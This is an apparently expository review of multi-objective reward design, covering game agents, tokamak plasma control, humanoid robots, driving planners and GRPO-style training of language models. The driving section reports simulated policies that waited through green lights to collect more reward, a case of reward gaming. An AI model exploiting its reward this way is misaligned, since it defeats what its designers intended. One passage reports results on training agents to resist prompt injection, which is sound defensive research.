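The robot waits, faces the same choice again, and so waits forever. Each learner's estimate would be correct if that learner were in control, but they can't both be in control. The true value of waiting is at most 0.9, since the robot can make only one delivery afterwards. With two equal rewards, the robot waits forever at any discount factor above 0.5. Breaking ties at random does not help, because waiting has a strictly higher total than any other action.

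The remedy is for both learners to estimate what follows from the action that the arbitrator will actually choose. Sarsa does this by using the agent's real next action, whereas Q-learning uses the one the learner prefers. If the robot currently always waits, both learners value waiting at 0 because it leads to nothing, so the sum favours a delivery. If the arbitrator settles on going up, the learner for the upper floor values waiting at 0.9 and the other values it at 0. Their sum of 0.9 is less than the 1 for going up at once, so the robot makes its delivery.

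Laroche and colleagues prove in general that this restores the correct total. Let s′ be the next state and a* the action with the highest sum there. Learner j moves its estimate towards rⱼ + γQⱼ(s′, a*), where rⱼ is its reward and Qⱼ its value estimate. Adding these targets for all learners gives

Σ rⱼ + γ Σ Qⱼ(s′, a*) = r + γ max Q(s′, a)

where r is the total reward, Q is the sum of the estimates, and the maximum is over all actions a. The right-hand side is the target of a single Q-learner with the total reward. So the many learners together do exactly what one learner would do.

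The proof requires each learner to observe the whole state. The learner for one pellet usually observes only Ms. Pac-Man and that pellet, so it learns fast but can't predict how the arbitrator will respond to a ghost elsewhere. Designers therefore have to choose between simple learners and a guarantee that the total is correct.

Laroche and colleagues compared the options on Pac-Boy, a simplified game with up to 75 fruits and two ghosts that move at random. When each learner assumed that it would be in control and the discount factor γ was 0.9, Pac-Boy went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. With γ at 0.4, the same learners played almost perfectly, because distant fruits no longer had enough influence to keep Pac-Boy in place. But such a low γ also makes the signal from distant fruits very faint. With random noise added to the rewards, these learners did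 worse than learners that estimated the arbitrator's choices, even when the latter faced noise with a hundred times the variance. Learning about the joint policy also gave nearly optimal play without noise, although each learner saw only part of the state.

The Ms. Pac-Man program takes a third approach. Its learners estimate values as if all later moves were random. Because they all share this assumption, their values add up correctly, but the total is the value of moving at random after the next step. This works better than one might expect, because a random walker also reaches nearby pellets sooner than distant ones. In the experiment with five fruits, separate learners did better with this assumption than when each assumed it would be in control.

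The assumption also makes ghosts look more dangerous than they are to a player who can avoid them. Van Seijen and colleagues' first version played badly because it kept repeating the same poor game. They then gave each action a random extra value during the first 50 steps, and the score rose to about 10,000 before it began to fall. When only a few pellets were left, their combined value was too small to outweigh the negative value of the ghosts, and Ms. Pac-Man could not finish the level. Further learning made this worse. They solved this by rescaling the combined values of everything that scores points to a range from 0 to 1 and reducing the ghost multiplier to −10, so that a few remaining pellets mattered as much as a full maze had before.

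They also added a second source of exploration, which favoured actions the program had seldom tried. Every combination of settings passed 10,000 points during training except the one with no exploration at all.

Because of the rescaling, the program's choices do not follow a fixed weighted sum of the separate values. But the researchers fixed the whole rule in advance and measured success by the game's score throughout. They describe their method as using multi-objective learning to pursue a single reward more efficiently. The task started with one reward, so one reward is enough to express its goal.

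The results count against the strongest form of the design claim. Combining the rewards before the learner receives them would have thrown away information that made the game much easier to learn. Laroche and colleagues found the same in a test without exploration, in which a neural network learned from the exact values of 1,000 positions in a fruit-collecting game. The network had the most difficulty learning the values for the best possible play. The simpler totals from learners that each assume they control the agent were easier, and separate values for each fruit were easier still. So a less accurate target can lead to better play when experience is limited.

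### Curiosity as a second reward

In some games an agent that moves at random almost never scores, so it has nothing to learn from. A common remedy is to add a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) calculates this reward with two neural networks. The first has random weights that never change, and the second learns to predict the first network's output from the same screen image. The second network's error is small for screens like those it has often seen and large for new ones, so the error can serve as the added reward.

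The agent has two value estimates, known as heads, one for future score and one for future novelty. From experiments on several Atari games with very rare rewards, the paper concludes that agents can benefit from the flexibility of keeping the two reward streams separate.

It also describes a limit of the method. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, each key opens only one door. To complete the first level, the player must save two keys for a pair of distant doors instead of using them on two others that are easier to find and earn points at once. The novelty reward was enough for short-term choices, such as whether to touch an object, but not for a plan this long. The agent would save the keys only if it expected enough novelty from doing so to make up for the lost points.

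*Agent57* (2020) extends the approach and outperforms the human benchmark on all 57 games of a standard Atari collection. It estimates the value of score and novelty separately and trains a family of policies, each with its own weight on novelty and its own discount factor. Another learning rule selects among these policies during training, so the agent can explore more in one game than in another without a person adjusting the weights.

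Agent57 needed a great deal of experience. On the game Alien, it scored about 3,100 points after a billion frames and about 253,000 after 90 billion, according to *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022). That paper's own agent, MEME, scored about 84,000 after a billion. On Asterix, MEME scored 862,000 points after 200 million frames, while Agent57 scored 763,000 after 90 billion. These figures compare whole systems, so they do not measure how much either agent gained from separate value estimates.

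Some more direct evidence suggests that separate estimates can help for reasons unrelated to goals. *When should agents explore?* (2021) adds a novelty head to a network that already estimates the score, and warns against comparing this agent's results directly with those of agents without one. Predicting novelty may improve what the shared parts of the network learn, even if the agent makes little use of the prediction.

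### A discount factor for each stream

Separate value estimates let a designer make the agent look further ahead for one reward than for another. If the discount factor is 0.999 for the score and 0.99 for novelty, a score reward 500 steps away keeps 61% of its value, while a novelty reward at that distance keeps less than 1%. This can be useful because picking up a key may not raise the score until hundreds of steps later. Distant novelty is harder to predict, since the agent may see similar places on the way, which would shrink the reward. If the agent received the sum of the two rewards, it would have to discount both at the same rate.

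The choice of discount factors does not always matter much. Van Seijen and colleagues tried 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99 separately for points and ghosts, and every combination gave very good results. Higher values tended to be better for the ghosts, and the value for points made less difference.

But different discount factors can change what kind of goal the agent has. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of a person who can either work or play each day. Play earns 0.5 on one reward, which has a discount factor of 0.5 because the pleasure of play is mostly immediate. Work earns 0.3 on another reward, which has a discount factor of 0.9. The value of a plan is the sum of its two returns.

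| Plan | Return from play | Return from work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But tomorrow the person faces the same choice with the same values, so the best plan is again to play for one day and then work. Someone who follows this reasoning every day plays forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

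No Markov reward gives the same ranking as the last column. In that ranking, playing once and then working is better than always working. If we add a day of play to the start of each plan, they become "play twice, then work" and "play once, then work", which total 3.18 and 3.20, so the preference reverses. This breaks temporal γ-indifference, the axiom under which a shared first step can weaken a preference but never reverse it.

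Pitis proves a general version of this result, in which each objective has its own discount factor and preferences that obey von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. The combined preference must obey the same axioms, be indifferent between two options whenever every objective is, and still favor the same plans for tomorrow when tomorrow comes. No method of combining the objectives meets all these conditions if every objective can affect the outcome and their discount factors may differ.

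The proof uses two policies that are equally good for the first objective but not for the second. The combined preference between them can come only from the second objective, so delaying both policies by a step must weaken that preference by the second objective's discount factor. Another pair of policies, equally good for the second objective, shows that a delay must also weaken the combined preference by the first objective's factor. Both can be true only if the two factors are the same. This is why earlier results on weighted sums, including Skalse and Abate's theorem, assume one discount factor for all the rewards.

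### Adding a clock

Pitis also shows how to repair the combination by adding a weight for each objective to the state. After each step, the agent multiplies each weight by that objective's discount factor divided by the combined one. In the example, if the combined discount factor is 0.9, the weight of work stays at 1, while the weight of play falls to 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 after one day. On the first day, play earns 0.5 and work earns 0.3. On the second, play earns only 0.28, so the person works from then on. The weighted reward is an ordinary scalar reward on a larger state. When the discount factors are constant, the weights depend only on how many steps have passed, so the agent only needs to remember that number.

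Pitis is uneasy about holding an agent to such a plan, because the weights preserve the preferences of the first day. This means letting the preferences of one moment determine all later choices, which is especially troubling if the moments stand for different generations. The paper suggests a compromise called historical discounting, in which the agent adds a little of its current preferences to the weights at each step. In the work and play example, the person still plays once and then works, as long as the older preferences fade slowly enough. Pitis also leaves open whether any discount rate is objectively right. If one were, all objectives could use it and the problem would disappear.

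An agent that adds up its two value estimates at each step has no such clock. Given the choice between work and play, it would play forever, even if both heads correctly predicted the results of its actual policy. Today's choice doesn't affect which choices are available tomorrow, so the two actions differ only in today's reward, which is 0.2 higher for play. Russell and Zimdars's remedy doesn't help, because the learners already evaluate the same policy and differ only in how much they discount future reward.

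A curious agent is less likely to get stuck in this way, because the second network learns to predict familiar screens and the reward for visiting them falls towards zero. The novelty reward therefore also depends on the agent's history, which is another reason it isn't a Markov reward on the states of the game. Pitis notes that many popular exploration methods have this property. To make the reward Markov, the state would have to include the second network's current weights as well as the clock.

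Whether these agents have a goal that no scalar reward can express therefore depends on whose goal is meant. Their designers want a high score, which is a single number, and add a novelty reward because it helps the agent find points. The designers also choose the weights and discount factors, although Agent57 adapts its choice among the policies it is given. Each of those policies has one weight and one discount factor, so its two rewards could be added into a single reward if the state recorded what the agent had already seen.

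The case is different for someone who values both streams for their own sake and discounts them differently, like the person who wants both work and play. Their goal is a counterexample to the expressibility claim if the reward may depend only on the original state and action. If the state also includes a clock, their goal is no longer a counterexample, but the patrol robot's constraint on averages still is.

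## Many reward terms in fusion, robotics and driving

Unlike the games in the previous section, fusion machines, robots and cars don't come with a score. Engineers who train controllers for them have to build a reward from many separate aims, some of which conflict. Most still give the controller one number at each step, but how they compute that number greatly affects what the controller learns.

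### A score for a plasma

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold an extremely hot gas, or plasma, away from its walls. The same magnetic coils control the plasma's current, position and shape, so correcting one can upset another. Engineers normally use several controllers side by side and a program that works out the plasma's shape in real time. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) replaced the controllers and the program with one neural network on TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne.

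The network receives 92 readings 10,000 times a second: 34 of magnetic flux from loops of wire, 38 of the magnetic field at single points from small probes, 19 of the currents in the control coils, and one of the difference in current between two of the coils. It also receives the targets for that moment, and it sets the voltages of 19 coils. The targets vary between experiments and can include the plasma's current and position, 32 points on its boundary, its elongation (height relative to width), and the locations of its X-points, where its magnetic boundary crosses itself.

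None of the 92 readings is a reward. The network learned in a simulator, where the researchers could calculate the reward from the simulated plasma's actual shape. Nobody can observe the shape directly on the real machine. The researchers reconstructed it from the magnetic readings only after each experiment, to check the result.

Degrave and colleagues compute the reward in three steps:

1. For each objective, take the difference between the actual value and the target. If the objective has many parts, such as the points on the boundary, merge their differences into one.
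2. Convert the difference into a score between 0 and 1, using a smooth curve that still rewards small improvements when the error is large.
3. Combine the scores into a single number between 0 and 1, usually with a weighted geometric mean or a function that gives most weight to the worst score.

The reward is scaled so that a perfect second of control earns 100, and the controller receives a large negative reward if the plasma reaches a forbidden condition.

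Suppose the scores for current, position and shape are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. Their ordinary average is 0.63, and raising any one of them by 0.1 adds 0.03. Their geometric mean, the cube root of their product, is 0.43. Raising the shape score by 0.1 adds 0.11 to the geometric mean, while raising the current score by 0.1 adds 0.015, so the network gains most by improving its lowest score.

The trained network controlled the real plasma without further adjustment. In the basic test, its typical error was 0.62 kiloamperes in the current and 0.75 cm in the shape, well within the researchers' targets of 5 kiloamperes and 2 cm. Other networks produced several unusual shapes, and one held two separate plasmas in the vessel at once for a fifth of a second. When the reward covered only position and current, the network produced a rounder plasma, which is easier to keep stable.

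### Fusion control since 2022

*Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023) lists the difficulty of choosing a reward among the obstacles to wider use. The reward has to be a scalar that a network can learn from and that also makes the network accurate.

Researchers have since moved to other machines. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of learned controllers on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. The better controllers kept the plasma's shape within about 1.5 cm of the target and its centre within 1 cm. The controllers used 69 to 94 magnetic sensors, but each learned from a single reward for closeness to the target. *State-Space Model-Enabled Reinforcement Learning for Magnetic Configuration Control on EXL-50U* (2026) reports stable control of a plasma's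 current and position on a machine in China. *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* (gHale, 2026) reports that researchers at Princeton have tested a framework called PACMAN in five experiments on a real fusion machine. PACMAN leaves split-second decisions to AI and the choice of goals to people.

Recent work in simulation still combines the objectives nonlinearly. Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, trained a controller for the start of a discharge on EAST, a Chinese tokamak, when the plasma has to grow and change shape. They reject a plain weighted sum because it lets the controller give up one objective for another. They instead use a smooth minimum of the scores rₖ:

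R = Σ wₖrₖ, where wₖ = exp(−5rₖ) / Σⱼ exp(−5rⱼ)

Suppose one controller scores 0.9 for current and 0.3 for shape, and another scores 0.5 for both. Averaging the scores gives the first controller a higher reward, 0.6 to 0.5, but the smooth minimum gives the second a higher reward, 0.5 to 0.328. Oddly, if the first controller's score for current rises from 0.9 to 1, its reward under the smooth minimum falls slightly, from 0.328 to 0.321, because the formula then gives even more weight to the low score for shape.

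Other parts of the reward can also reintroduce trade-offs. Adishchev and colleagues add 1 to the reward at every step once the plasma has moved away from the wall and into its final type of shape. Around this transition, the controller stretched the plasma much faster than its targets required, apparently because a smooth transition brought more reward than accurate tracking. In 1,024 simulated tests with different targets, it completed the transition in 86% of cases and held the new shape to the end in 58%. Most failures occurred at high currents, where the targets may be physically impossible to reach without extra heating.

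In *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, Choi, Nam and Seo (2026) compute the reward by multiplying two scores, one for the energy stored in a simulated plasma and one for the safety factor, which measures how the magnetic field lines twist and matters for stability. Each score is 1 when there is no error and falls to 0.1 when the error reaches 200 megajoules for energy or 2.0 for the safety factor. Because the scores are multiplied, a low score on either quantity lowers the whole reward, but the formula still fixes how errors in one trade off against errors in the other. An error of 100 megajoules with a perfect safety factor gives a reward of 0.37, the same as an error of 1.0 in the safety factor with perfect energy.

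### A critic for each group of rewards

A humanoid robot that has fallen over has to right its body, kneel, rise and then stay standing. Huang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures*, trained the Unitree G1, a robot 1.32 m tall, to do this with a system called HoST. It has more than two dozen reward terms in four groups:

| Group | Weight | Examples |
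|---|---|---|
| Task | 2.5 | High head, upright body |
| Style | 1 | Feet not too far apart, hips not too twisted |
| Regularisation | 0.1 | Low forces in the joints, smooth movement |
| After standing up | 1 | Little movement, correct height |

Each group has its own critic, which learns to predict the return from that group's rewards alone. For each action that the robot tried, the system calculates four advantages, one per group. It then merges them into one:

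A = Σ wᵢ(Aᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ

Here wᵢ is the group's weight, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of that group's advantages in the latest batch of experience. Training then makes the policy more likely to choose actions with positive A and less likely to choose actions with negative A.

This differs in principle from using one critic because it divides by σᵢ. Without the division, and with perfect estimates, the weighted advantages would add up to the advantage for the weighted sum of the rewards. Suppose the style advantages in a batch typically vary by 10 and the task advantages by 0.1. In a plain sum, the style advantages would determine almost all of the result. After the division, both vary by 1, and the weights of 2.5 and 1 determine their influence. Because the spreads change during training, the robot in effect learns from a weighted sum whose weights keep changing, as in Girgis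 and colleagues' method for constraints.

With four critics, the simulated robot stood up and stayed standing in 94.2% to 99.8% of attempts, depending on whether it started on flat ground, on a platform, against a wall or on a slope. With one critic and the same reward functions, it never succeeded. The four-critic version then succeeded in all 20 laboratory attempts on the real robot.

The difference is striking, but it doesn't show that separate critics are necessary. Removing them also removed the separate scaling of each group, and the reward weights may have suited the original version better. The result also concerns only how to learn the task. A single reward can still define the task, since Huang and colleagues count an attempt as a success if the robot rises above a certain height and stays there.

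A smaller comparison shows how easily such differences can mislead. In *Critic Architecture Matters*, Yardımcı (2026) trained the same model of robot to walk and reach for targets, once with one critic and once with separate critics for the legs and arm. In the first test, the two-critic policy took 6.5 simulation steps to reach a target while standing, and the one-critic policy took 22.6. But the test held the robot's fingers open, and the one-critic policy had spent most of its training moving them. When Yardımcı let that policy move the fingers again, it took 8.3 steps, which reduced the two-critic policy's advantage from 3.5 times to 1.3 times. Even the remaining advantage can't be attributed to the critics, because the two runs also differed in their training tasks, reward weights and update rules.

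Researchers also separate the groups for other reasons. *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* (2025) trains a legged robot with an arm, and gives the timing of footsteps its own critic because rewards for it arrive much less often than those for walking or moving the arm. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) uses one critic with a separate output for each reward, and ranks the rewards by priority. Each reward gives a direction in which to change the policy. When two directions conflict, the method removes the part of the lower-priority direction that opposes the higher-priority one. This resembles the rule that compares policies on parcels only when they are equally safe, but it applies to each learning step, not to the final ranking of policies.

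HoST's policy relies on measurements of the robot's rotation and its joints' positions and speeds, not on camera images. In some outdoor tests, the robot bumped into things around it. Huang and colleagues suggest letting it sense its surroundings, which would give the policy more inputs but need not change HoST's four groups of rewards.

### A simpler reward for driving

Designers of driving programs often add up many reward terms. Roach, an older planner, earns reward for matching a speed, position and direction set by hand-written rules. Such a reward makes learning easier because it gives feedback at every moment. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) found that programs also learn bad habits from it.

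Some policies learned to wait at green lights. The desired speed at a red light is zero, so a car standing still there earns the full reward for speed. Traffic lights in the CARLA simulator are red for long periods and green only briefly, so these policies sat through the green phase and collected more reward at the next red light. Many training runs eventually got past this, but the trained cars still slowed down as they approached a green light.

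Jaeger and colleagues replaced the sum with a reward based on progress along the route:

reward = (percentage of the route completed in this step) × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

Each p is 1 if the car obeys a rule, such as the speed limit, and less than 1 if it doesn't. A serious offence, such as a collision, ends the drive, so the car can make no more progress. T is 1 for a collision or running a red light, and otherwise 0. The reward for a whole route is only 100, and a car that stands still gets none, so the car no longer gains by waiting at a green light.

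At first the new reward seemed worse. The table shows the Driving Score, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for every offence. The mini-batch size is the number of experience samples used in each policy update.

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach's sum | 34 | 2 |
| Progress along the route | 21 | 38 |

With the larger mini-batch, the car trained on the sum did not drive at all on many routes. Standing still earned good rewards for position and direction, which offset the poor ones for speed. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that large mini-batches smooth out the random variation in learning that would otherwise help a policy escape such a trap.

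Large mini-batches matter because they let many computers collect experience in parallel. With 300 million samples, CaRL reached a Driving Score of 64 on a set of 36 routes, compared with 22 for Roach trained by its original recipe and 62 for a network that imitated a rule-based driver. That rule-based driver scored 73, but it had advance information about the hazards on each route. The gap between CaRL and Roach reflects the amount of training as well as the reward. In the smaller experiment, the best result with the new reward was only four points above the best with the old one. The new reward helped mainly because the policy kept improving with more data.

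On nuPlan, a simulator based on recordings of real traffic, CaRL scored 91.3 when the other cars replayed their recorded movements and 90.6 when they reacted to it. The best earlier learned planner in the comparison scored 89.6 and 82.7, and the best rule-based planner scored 92.8 and 92.1. For nuPlan, the designers had to add a second reward term, a small bonus for every moment without a serious offence, because the simulation continues after the car finishes its route.

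GIGAFLOW, another driving system, keeps many reward terms but varies their weights at random during training and gives the weights to the policy as an input. A person chooses good weights after training. Jaeger and colleagues report that a larger version of CaRL scored 93.1 on nuPlan with reactive traffic, close to GIGAFLOW's 93.8, using a thousandth as many samples. The two needed similar amounts of computing because GIGAFLOW's simulator is much faster.

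Roach's reward is also a single number at each step, so its failure shows that designers can choose the wrong reward but isn't evidence against the expressibility claim. CaRL's result partly supports the design claim, because one simple reward worked better than a carefully shaped sum, but the simple reward still contains many rules about how to drive.

CaRL plans from a map of its surroundings that the simulator provides. A real car would have to get the same information from cameras, radar or lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Using all three would change how accurately the car could locate other cars, but its progress and offences would still produce one reward.

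### Combining at each step and combining totals

A product or a smooth minimum is not a weighted sum, so these rewards may seem to conflict with the theorem that only a weighted sum will do. They don't, because the theorem concerns rules that combine the returns of whole policies. If r₁ to rₖ are the scores at one step and f is any function, then

f(r₁(s, a), …, rₖ(s, a))

depends only on the state s and the action a. It is therefore an ordinary Markov reward, and the agent maximises its expected sum like any other. By contrast, f(G₁, …, Gₖ), where each G is a total over a whole run, cannot in general be divided into a fixed amount for each state and action.

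Suppose a plasma controller runs for two steps and f multiplies the scores for current and shape.

| Controller | First step | Second step | Sum of the two products | Product of the two totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Alternating | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 |

Combining the scores at each step suits a plasma, which needs the right current and the right shape at the same time. It would not work for the patrolling robot, which can't be at the gate and the store at once. The product of its two rewards is 0 at every step, whatever it does, so a good patrol can only be described by a rule about the total of each reward over time.

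CaRL uses both kinds of rule. Its reward multiplies progress and penalties at each step, but the Driving Score multiplies quantities for the whole route. Suppose an offence multiplies the score by 0.65. If a car commits it after 80% of the route, its score falls by 28 points, from 80 to 52. After 10% of the route, the same offence immediately lowers the score by only 3.5 points, but everything the car gains later is also worth 35% less. The loss from an offence depends on what happened before it, and no reward based only on the car's present situation and action can reproduce this.

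Both rules rank a drive that covers the whole route without an offence highest, but they can rank other drives differently. Suppose one car has a collision after 10% of the route but would finish if allowed to continue, and another stops halfway without an offence. If the collision multiplies the score by 0.65, the first car has a Driving Score of 65 and the second has 50. In training, the collision ends the first drive, so the first car's reward is 10 − 1 = 9, while the second car's is 50.

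A designer who wanted to train on the Driving Score itself could add the distance covered and the penalties so far to the state, as with other goals that depend on history. Adishchev and colleagues' reward also requires a little memory, because the bonus for the new shape begins only after ten observations of it. If a regulator limited the average number of collisions across a fleet, memory would not be enough, because that limit is a constraint on an average, like the patrolling robot's.

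## Language models trained on several rewards at once

Developers of language models usually combine several scores into one number. But their most common training method then rescales that number for each prompt based on how well the model currently does on it, which makes it harder to tell what the model learns to maximise.

Suppose a developer trains a model on mathematics problems. A program scores each finished answer for a correct result, the required format and an acceptable length. Because the scores arrive only at the end, one can treat the task as a single-step MDP in which the prompt is the state and the whole answer is the action.

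### How GRPO turns scores into updates

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method that LACONIC builds on to shorten answers, handles several rewards by adding them up. For each prompt, it samples a group of answers, often 8 or 16, and gives each one the advantage

A = (R − μ)/σ

where R is the answer's total score, μ is the group's average total, and σ is the standard deviation, or spread, of the totals. Training then makes every token more likely in answers with a positive advantage, and less likely in answers with a negative one. The group average takes the place of a critic, so the developer doesn't have to train a second network to estimate values.

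### A separate spread for each reward

Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA pointed out in *GDPO* (2026) that dividing by σ can hide how much better one answer is than another. Suppose two answers are scored on two goals, with 1 point for each goal met. If one answer meets neither goal and the other meets one, the totals are 0 and 1 and the advantages are −1 and 1. If the better answer meets both goals, the totals are 0 and 2, but σ doubles too, so the advantages are still −1 and 1.

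Group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation (GDPO) computes a separate advantage for each reward and then adds them up, much as Girgis and colleagues do for constraints. An answer that meets both goals now gets an advantage of 1 for each, so the summed advantages are −2 and 2. If it meets only one goal, the sums remain −1 and 1. (The GDPO paper prints 1.41 and 0.71 because it uses a slightly different formula for the standard deviation.) GDPO then rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts so that updates do not grow with the number of rewards. Without this step, some training runs failed to converge.

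*Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (Zhu, Su and Liu, 2026) proposed the same separate normalisation in the same month, for models that identify car types or plant species in pictures.

In larger groups, the change also affects which answers gain the most. In this example, one of four answers is correct and two are short enough:

| Answer | Correct | Short | Total | Advantage in GRPO | Sum in GDPO, before the batch step |
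|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but too long | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Wrong but short | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Wrong but short | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Wrong and too long | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

GDPO favours the correct answer because correctness is rarer in this group and so has a smaller spread. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captions, proves that GRPO's advantages depend only on the combined reward, and says that this loses information about trade-offs. A defender of GRPO can reply that a developer who gives correctness and brevity equal weight has already declared the first three answers equally good, so the tie is what the developer asked for. This reply doesn't work for the example with two answers, where GRPO loses information about the size of the total.

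GDPO does not separate every combination of scores that GRPO treats as a tie. Suppose each of three answers meets exactly one of two goals, with scores of (1, 1, 0) on one and (0, 0, 1) on the other. The normalised scores are (0.71, 0.71, −1.41) and (−0.71, −0.71, 1.41), which cancel when added, so GDPO gives zero, as GRPO does. Liu and colleagues nevertheless offer this as a case where GDPO keeps a signal that GRPO loses.

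### What GDPO gained

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on tool calling, mathematics and coding. For tool calling, a model had to choose functions and fill in their arguments, and it received up to 1 for format and between −3 and 3 for correctness. For mathematics, it received 1 for a correct answer and 1 for using no more than 4,000 tokens. The table shows some of the results as percentages.

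| Test and model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Accuracy | 17.88 | 30.18 | 32.81 |
| | Correct format | 4.74 | 76.33 | 80.66 |
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5 3B | Accuracy | 31.90 | 39.20 | 40.87 |
| | Correct format | 58.37 | 81.64 | 82.23 |
| AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 |
| | Over the length limit | 91.5 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
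| AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1 7B | Accuracy | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| | Over the length limit | 85.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3 4B | Accuracy | 63.7 | 54.6 | 56.9 |
| | Over the length limit | 71.3 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

The length limit lowered every model's accuracy on AIME, but GDPO made the drop smaller. Across all five mathematics tests and three models, GDPO kept more answers within the limit in all 15 comparisons but was more accurate in only ten. In coding, with rewards for passing tests and for short correct programs, GDPO raised the pass rate on all four test sets by 1.1 to 3.3 points. With a third reward for programs that run without errors, the pass rates were about equal, but GDPO's programs had fewer bugs and exceeded the limit less often.

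A simpler remedy is to skip the division by the spread, as the developers of the open model DeepSeek-V3.2 did. Totals of (0, 1) and (0, 2) then give different advantages, (−0.5, 0.5) and (−1, 1). But when Liu and colleagues tried this on tool calling, the smaller model never learned the format and scored 0% on it. The larger range of the correctness score can't fully explain this, because ordinary GRPO adds up the same scores. The division may help because it enlarges the advantages in groups whose answers differ only in format.

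Changing the reward mattered about as much as changing the method. Liu and colleagues wanted the model to put correctness before brevity, but cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference. They then gave the length reward only for correct answers. With GDPO, the 7B model's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above its level before training, though 12.3% of answers now exceeded the length limit. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, slightly more than the gain from switching to GDPO. The new length reward is the product of two scores, so adding it to the correctness reward still gives an ordinary scalar reward.

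Normalising each reward separately may not be enough by itself. In *LightningRL*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) used this method to train a diffusion language model, which can fill in many tokens at once, to be both accurate and fast. To keep training stable, they also reinforced correct answers directly and skipped prompts whose sampled answers were all wrong or all almost equally fast.

### Rewards that rise and fall together

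The spread of a sum depends on how its parts vary together. For two rewards,

σ² = σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂

where σ₁ and σ₂ are their separate spreads and ρ is their correlation, which is 1 when they always rise and fall together and −1 when they always move in opposite directions. GRPO therefore makes smaller updates when its rewards agree and larger ones when they conflict. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) counts this as a fault, because conflicting rewards can push the divisor towards zero and so turn noise into large advantages. The paper uses GDPO to avoid this.

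Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, instead consider the dependence on correlation useful. They object only that rewards with a large range dominate it. They keep the summed reward but divide it by the square root of the sum of all the correlations, including each varying reward's correlation of 1 with itself. This changes the size of each prompt's update but not its direction.

Their method still has the problem that motivated GDPO. When it compares two answers and one meets neither of two goals, the formula gives advantages of −0.5 and 0.5 whether the other answer meets one goal or both. The method can also amplify noise. If two rewards with different ranges always move in opposite directions, their correlations add up to zero while their sum still varies, so only a small constant in the divisor keeps the advantages finite.

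Yet CorrGRPO did better than GDPO on coding problems. Hu and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on seven rewards, including ones for valid syntax, successful compilation, speed and passing every test. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved across four test sets.

| Model size | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 25.96 | 25.95 | 28.05 |
| 1.5B | 35.59 | 35.40 | 36.39 |
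| 3B | 43.29 | 43.41 | 45.56 |
| 7B | 47.28 | 48.88 | 51.49 |

GDPO has almost no advantage over GRPO except in the largest model. This result may differ from NVIDIA's because many of these rewards depend on one another, since a program can't pass its tests unless it compiles. Another method succeeds without changing the direction of each prompt's update, which suggests that how much each prompt counts can matter more than keeping the rewards separate.

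Hu and colleagues also trained agents to complete tasks while resisting malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. These goals conflict because an agent can resist every attack by doing nothing. On Agent Security Bench, a separate set of tests, a 7B model completed 64.75% of ordinary tasks before training, but only 30% after GRPO and 59.75% after CorrGRPO. On another test, InjecAgent, attacks on this model succeeded 13.53% of the time after GRPO and 6.17% after CorrGRPO. The gains in tool calling are less certain. For two of three models, accuracy on the main test rose by only 1.4 points, which is about one of the test's 80 examples.

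### Giving each reward to the right tokens

All these methods give every token in an answer the same advantage. If a model writes a perfect database query but omits a formatting tag, the penalty for the missing tag also applies to the query's tokens. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called MRTPO, which starts from GDPO's separate advantage for each reward and gives more of that advantage to the tokens the reward concerns.

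To find the tokens relevant to each reward, the model predicts each token of its own answer in two contexts. One contains the information behind every reward, such as the required format, the database's error message and a correct query, and the other omits the information for one reward. The more the model's prediction at a token differs between the two contexts, the more relevant the token is to that reward. In one example, the model queried a table called "telefone", which did not exist. Removing the error message changed the prediction mostly at that word, so that word received more of the penalty.

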